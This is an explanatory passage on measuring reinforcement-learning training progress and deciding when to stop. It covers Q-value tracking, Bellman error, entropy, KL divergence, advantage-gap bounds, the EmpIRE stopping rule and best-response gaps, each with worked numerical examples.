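Even when reward per episode measures the right thing, it is noisy and does not show how much better another policy could do. Training also produces metrics that are smoother and take less compute, but most of them do not measure how good the policy is. A few tests do bound how far a policy is from optimal, but they need information that is hard to get for a neural network.

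### Predicted Q-values

Mnih and colleagues tracked their network's predictions alongside its game scores. Before training, they ran a random policy and kept a fixed set of the states it visited. During training, they regularly took the highest predicted Q-value in each of these states and averaged the results. On all seven games, this average rose much more smoothly than the score.

The average prediction is smooth partly because it uses the same states each time and needs no new episodes, so there is no sampling error. Each measurement also takes little computation, with one pass through the network per state. But the states come from a random policy, which may never reach the situations that a good player has to handle. The predictions also refer to clipped and discounted rewards, so they are not on the same scale as game scores.

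A bigger problem is maximization bias, the same effect that inflates the score of the best checkpoint. Suppose a state has four actions, each worth 10, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 11.03. Q-learning uses this highest estimate in its targets, so the excess passes to earlier states, where taking another maximum adds to it. If errors of this size kept arising in every state, the predictions could rise steadily until the excess reached about 1.03/(1 − γ), or roughly 100 points for γ = 0.99, even though the agent had learned nothing.

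In the Atari experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, runs with predictions above the highest possible value tended to score worse. When this limit is known, predictions above it show overestimation without any extra measurement. Below the limit, the only way to tell learning from overestimation is to compare the predictions with actual returns.

### Checking the critic against actual returns

If a critic is well designed and learns successfully, MathWorks notes, its prediction at the start of an episode approaches the true discounted return on average. A fair comparison takes four steps:

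1. Freeze the network and run, say, 100 episodes with the policy that the critic evaluates. For DQN, this is the greedy policy.
2. Record the predicted Q-value of the first action in each episode.
3. Calculate each episode's discounted return, using the same γ and the same reward changes as in training.
4. Subtract the average return from the average prediction.

For example, if a cart-pole agent always fails at step 200, its discounted return with γ = 0.99 is 86.6, so a critic that predicts 98 is 11.4 too high. Time limits also affect this comparison, because a critic that bootstraps at the 500-step limit should predict 100 for a perfect policy, while the discounted sum of the recorded rewards is 99.3.

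The check takes almost no extra work if the practitioner already runs test episodes. The practitioner can also use those episodes to check whether predictions at later steps match the discounted sum of the remaining rewards, as they should. This can reveal errors that a good match at the start would hide.

A good match shows that the critic accurately estimates how well the current policy performs, but the policy may still be poor. In the three-button example, the estimates for A and B are right on average, but button C gives a higher reward. A poor match doesn't prove the policy is bad either. Adding 50 to every Q-value in a state makes the predictions wrong but leaves the greedy action unchanged. The check is therefore most useful for deciding whether to trust other signals that depend on the critic.

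### Training loss and Bellman error

The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, it is the average target, r + γV(s′), minus the estimate V(s). Only the correct values make it zero in every state, so a small Bellman error looks like a sign of accurate values. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto et al., 2022) showed that a small error is a poor sign of accuracy, for two reasons.

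A small Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate value estimates, because errors in an estimate and its target can cancel. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so with γ = 0.99 the correct value is 100. If the estimate is 90 everywhere, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1, and the Bellman error is only 0.1. Now suppose the agent alternates between two states with estimates of 101 and 99. The targets are 99.01 and 100.99, so the Bellman error has a magnitude of 1.99 in both states. The first set of estimates has the smaller Bellman error but is ten times as far from the correct value.

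The other reason is that many different value estimates may satisfy the Bellman equation on a finite set of data. Suppose the data contain a thousand steps from state A to state B, all with zero reward, and no steps from B. If both true values are zero and the discount factor is 0.99, estimates of 99 for A and 100 for B are badly wrong but satisfy the equation exactly on every recorded step. So does any other pair in which A's estimate is 0.99 times B's. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that training can minimise the Bellman error without making the values more accurate, and demonstrate this on standard benchmarks.

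The training loss is usually harder to interpret than the Bellman error, because it compares each estimate with a single random target. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the correct estimate is 1, and the average squared loss at that estimate is also 1. An agent that switched to an action that always gives 0.5 could reduce its loss to zero while halving its average return.

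With a target network, the loss can be low even while the estimates diverge. In the two-state example where w grew 1.8-fold between refreshes of the target network, the gap between estimate and target shrank almost to zero over each 100 updates, then jumped at the next refresh to 1.8 times its size just after the previous one. Someone who checked the loss just before a refresh would have concluded that training had finished.

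### Entropy, policy change and gradient size

The entropy of a policy also takes little compute to measure, because it depends only on the action probabilities. It usually falls as the agent commits to particular actions, but it doesn't show whether those actions are the right ones. With two actions, a policy that picks the better one 99.9% of the time has the same entropy as one that picks it 0.1% of the time.

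A policy can still have high entropy when training is finished. Suppose the objective includes an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1, and one of two actions is worth 0.1 more than the other. The best policy for that objective picks the better action only 73% of the time, and its entropy stays at 84% of the maximum however long training lasts.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, a method for coordinating several language models, give an example of a policy that settled in the wrong place. They had pairs of agents play a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The language models stayed frozen, and training changed only a small network that chose high-level actions and settings. When the agents debated each move, their entropy stayed above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 throughout training. They did converge, but to a mixture of actions that left a lasting gap of about 0.14 between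 their combined return and the reference level. (In language models trained on checkable answers, falling entropy can signal a coming plateau, but the link depends on the training method.)

Another possible signal is the size of each policy change, commonly measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action probabilities before and after an update. It is close to zero when the policy has settled, but also when the learning rate is tiny or the gradient is flat. In the two-action policy gradient example, the agent starts with a 0.1% chance of picking the better action, and its first update has a KL divergence of about 5 × 10⁻¹². By this measure, training looks finished even though the policy is close to the worst possible. The divergence can also stay well above zero after performance has levelled off, because policy churn continues.

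Policy change works better as a safety limit than as a sign that training is finished. Xie and colleagues found that a KL divergence above 0.05 within one round of updates reliably indicated overshooting, and that a total drift above 0.3 from the original model indicated a risk of instability. Their fine-tuning method ends or rejects the current round of updates when the divergence passes its limit. Small changes are necessary but not sufficient for the stability condition in their theory.

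The size of the gradient is no more reliable, since in the two-action example it can be the same for a very bad policy and a very good one. The logged gradient is also an estimate, so noise keeps its size above zero. Suppose a policy picks two actions equally often, and each gives a reward of 0 or 2 at random. The true gradient is zero, but an estimate from 100 episodes typically has a size of about 0.07, and one from 10,000 episodes about 0.007. Whether the estimate falls below a threshold of 0.01 would therefore depend on the batch size rather than the policy.

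### The advantage gap

Ju and Lan wanted a stopping test that bounds the distance to the best possible policy. They compared reinforcement learning with linear programming, where standard methods give both the current objective value and a limit on how much it could still improve.

Let V(s) be the expected discounted return of the current policy π from state s, so that an action's advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The advantage gap is the most the agent could gain by changing its action once in s and then returning to π:

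g(s) = maxₐ A(s, a).

It is never negative, because V(s) is an average of the Q-values and the highest of them is at least as large as the average. Ju and Lan write their paper in terms of costs, so the signs there are reversed. Their bound is

g(s) ≤ V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ max_q g(q) / (1 − γ),

where V\*(s) is the best achievable return from s and the maximum covers every state q.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which compares π with any other policy π′. Let κ(q) be the share of discounted time that π′ spends in state q when it starts in s. These shares add up to 1, and κ(s) is at least 1 − γ because the first step takes place in s. The lemma is

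V′(s) − V(s) = Σ_q κ(q) Σₐ π′(a | q) A(q, a) / (1 − γ),

where V′ is the expected return of π′.

To see why it holds, we can add up the discounted advantages of the actions π′ takes from s. On average, the advantage at each step is the reward plus γ times V at the next state, minus V at the current state. In the discounted sum, V at each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves the discounted rewards, which add up to V′(s) on average, minus V(s).

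For the upper bound, let π′ be an optimal policy. None of its actions has an advantage above the largest gap, max_q g(q), and the shares add up to 1, so the right-hand side is at most max_q g(q)/(1 − γ).

For the lower bound, let π′ take the action with the largest advantage in each state. Every term in the sum is then at least zero, so the sum is at least the term for s, which is at least (1 − γ)g(s)/(1 − γ) = g(s). An optimal policy does at least as well as π′, so it outperforms π by at least g(s).

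Suppose γ = 0.99 and the largest gap in any state is 0.1. The policy's value is then at least 0.1 below optimal in that state and at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 below optimal in every state. The loss is exactly 0.1 if a better action would earn an extra 0.1 only once, and it reaches 10 if the same choice comes up at every step forever, since the policy then loses 0.1 per step before discounting. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the gap would have to be 0.01 or less in every state.

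*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), a paper on explaining learned behaviour with logical rules, uses a similar bound on the difference in return between two given policies. The bound sums advantages only over the states where the policies choose differently. It can show that a set of readable rules performs nearly as well as the network it replaces, but it doesn't show that either is close to optimal.

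### Testing the advantage gap

Ju and Lan first tested their approach on small tasks with known rules, where they could calculate the gap almost exactly. In one task, an agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid towards a target while avoiding traps, and 5% of its moves are random. They stopped training when the gap was zero up to rounding error, or when two successive greedy policies were identical. With γ = 0.99, a version of policy mirror descent with fast-growing step sizes took 20 iterations, and a more cautious version took 2,002. Neither TRPO nor REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, finished within 20,000 iterations. On a smaller taxi task, TRPO took only two iterations.

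They then assumed that the rules were unknown and estimated everything from samples. An estimate made during training needs no extra data, but it describes the average of all the policies so far. To judge the final policy alone, they froze it and drew new samples. This method works with a policy from any algorithm. The following results are averages over ten runs on the grid task, where lower costs are better:

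| γ | True cost of final policy | Estimated cost | Lower limit on optimal cost, from the exact gap | Lower limit, from the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.17 | 5.16 | 5.07 | 4.83 |
| 0.95 | 7.63 | 7.62 | 7.34 | 6.60 |
| 0.99 | 25.04 | 23.33 | 20.76 | 7.30 |

With γ = 0.9, the estimates show that no policy could cut the cost by more than about 6%. With γ = 0.99, the exact gap would rule out reductions above 17%, but the estimated gap rules out only those above about 70%, because the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies errors in the estimate by 100. These limits come from a tighter variant of the bound that adapts to each state and may be slightly too optimistic.

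When γ is close to 1 and the two limits are far apart, Ju and Lan advise using only the policy's estimated cost. This again means judging the policy by its average return, except that the return is discounted.

### Stopping when the data are good enough

A worst-case formula for the amount of data has to cover the hardest possible task, so it demands far too much for easy ones. Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a rule called EmpIRE that measures the difficulty from the data:

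1. Estimate the values from all the samples collected so far.
2. Calculate an upper limit on the largest error in any state.
3. Stop if the limit is below the target. Otherwise, collect more data until the total has doubled, and repeat.

The number of samples needed depends on how noisy the rewards and transitions are and on how far the noise spreads through later states. Suppose a task with one state goes on forever, the discount factor is 0.99, and each reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The estimated value is 100 times the average reward, so its standard error after n samples is 100/√n. Bringing two standard errors down to 1 takes 40,000 samples. If the rewards are 0.9 or 1.1 instead, it takes only 400. A stopping rule designed for the noisier task would use 40,000 samples on both tasks, while a rule that measures the noise could stop after about 400 on the second. In simulations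 with discount factors close to 1, EmpIRE used roughly a thousand times fewer samples than worst-case theory required.

EmpIRE doubles its data between checks, which keeps the number of checks small. Going from 10 samples to more than 40,000 takes only 12 doublings, and the guarantee covers all the checks together. Reward-based rules that check after every episode usually have no such guarantee. However, doubling means that EmpIRE may collect up to about twice as much data as necessary.

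The rule also works for the optimal Q-values, but, as with value iteration, small errors in the values can lead to a much larger loss of return for the greedy policy. If every estimate is within e of its correct value, this loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ), or 20 points for e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

EmpIRE assumes finitely many states and actions, and a simulator that can supply a random reward and next state for every state-action pair. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) gives a stopping rule for fixed-length episodes and a risk-sensitive objective. The rule works backwards from the last step, adding up the uncertainty about each step. It weights later states by the estimated probability that the chosen policy reaches them, so states it is unlikely to reach add little to the total. With high probability, the total at the start limits how far the policy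 is from optimal on the risk-sensitive scale. But the bound applies only to policies that this algorithm selects, and it needs separate estimates for every state, action and step.

### Why these tests are hard to use with neural networks

The upper bound on the optimality gap requires the advantage gap in every state, including states the policy never visits. Suppose an agent must open two doors in a row to reach a reward of 10, and its policy opens neither. Opening the first door and then following the policy earns nothing, so the advantage gap at the first door is zero. The gap is positive only in the room between the doors, which the policy never visits.

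The test also needs very accurate Q-values. If a network's estimates of Q(s, a) and V(s) can each be wrong by 1 point, the estimated gap can be wrong by 2. With γ = 0.99, that error can change the upper bound by up to 200 points. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be more than 100 points from optimal, so the bound would be useless.

Replacing the network's estimates with simulated returns takes a lot of computation. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than 460 steps ahead carry less than 1% of the total weight, so each simulation should last about that long. Running 100 simulations for each of four actions in 1,000 states would take 184 million steps, whereas Mnih and colleagues trained each of their agents on 10 million frames. If discounted returns had a standard deviation of 10, each average would still have a standard error of 1, too large to detect a gap of 0.1. The largest gap might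 also lie outside the 1,000 sampled states.

Even finding the best action in one state can be difficult when actions are continuous. Ju and Lan say that calculating the gap accurately may be intractable for general state and action spaces, and they leave the problem to later work.

The lower bound is much easier to use, because a large gap in a single state is enough to show that the policy can improve. If the simulator can return to a saved state, the practitioner can force a different first action, let the policy continue, and compare the discounted returns. If the change adds 5 points on average and new simulations confirm the gain, the policy is at least 5 points below optimal in that state. Failing to find an improvement does little to show that the policy is optimal, as the example of the two doors illustrates.

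### The average best-response gap

Xie and colleagues decide when to stop training with a measure that is related to the advantage gap but takes less computation. In a game with several agents, a best response is the policy that would earn one agent the most if the others kept theirs. Finding it exactly usually takes too much computation, so they use the critic's estimates instead. For each stored situation, they take the critic's highest estimate for any action and subtract its estimate for the action that the current policy takes. The average of these differences is the average best-response gap.

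Xie and colleagues state that this average is an upper bound on the optimality gap, up to constant factors, if the critic's training loss is below 0.001 and the stored data cover at least 80% of the situations that the agents can reach. In the Hanabi experiments, the average stayed above the measured optimality gap, which was typically 70% to 90% of the average. Stopping when the average fell below 0.1 produced policies close to those from full training. Xie and colleagues then used the same threshold in their larger experiments, without adjusting it for each task.

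Both conditions are hard to verify or meet in large tasks. Nobody can list every situation a group of language models could reach, so nobody can check whether the data cover 80% of them. A low loss is also weak evidence of accuracy if the critic trains on bootstrapped targets, as Fujimoto and colleagues showed. When the critic trains on observed returns, as it does in DICE's one-step tasks, the loss is more informative but may never get low enough. If half the answers are right and the critic cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones, its average squared loss cannot fall below 0.25.

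The test also depends on the critic being separate enough from the policy. A policy that always takes the action the critic rates highest has a gap of exactly zero, even if the critic is untrained. One of DICE's two algorithms uses a softmax of the critic's estimates as its policy. With two actions and a temperature of 0.1, the expected gap for such a policy is at most 0.028, so it would fall below the threshold of 0.1 whatever the true values were. An average can also hide a serious mistake. If the gap is 50 in one of 1,000 stored situations and zero in the others, the average is 0.05, which is still below the threshold.

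Even an exact best-response gap of zero means only that no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. Xie and colleagues analyse a game in which two agents each choose left or right. Each gets 1 if both choose left, 0.7 if both choose right, and nothing if their choices differ. If both choose right, either agent would lose by switching alone, so the gap is zero, although switching together would raise both rewards to 1. An entropy bonus with a weight above about 0.26 removes the extra equilibria in this game, but it also makes the agents choose more randomly, which lowers their reward.
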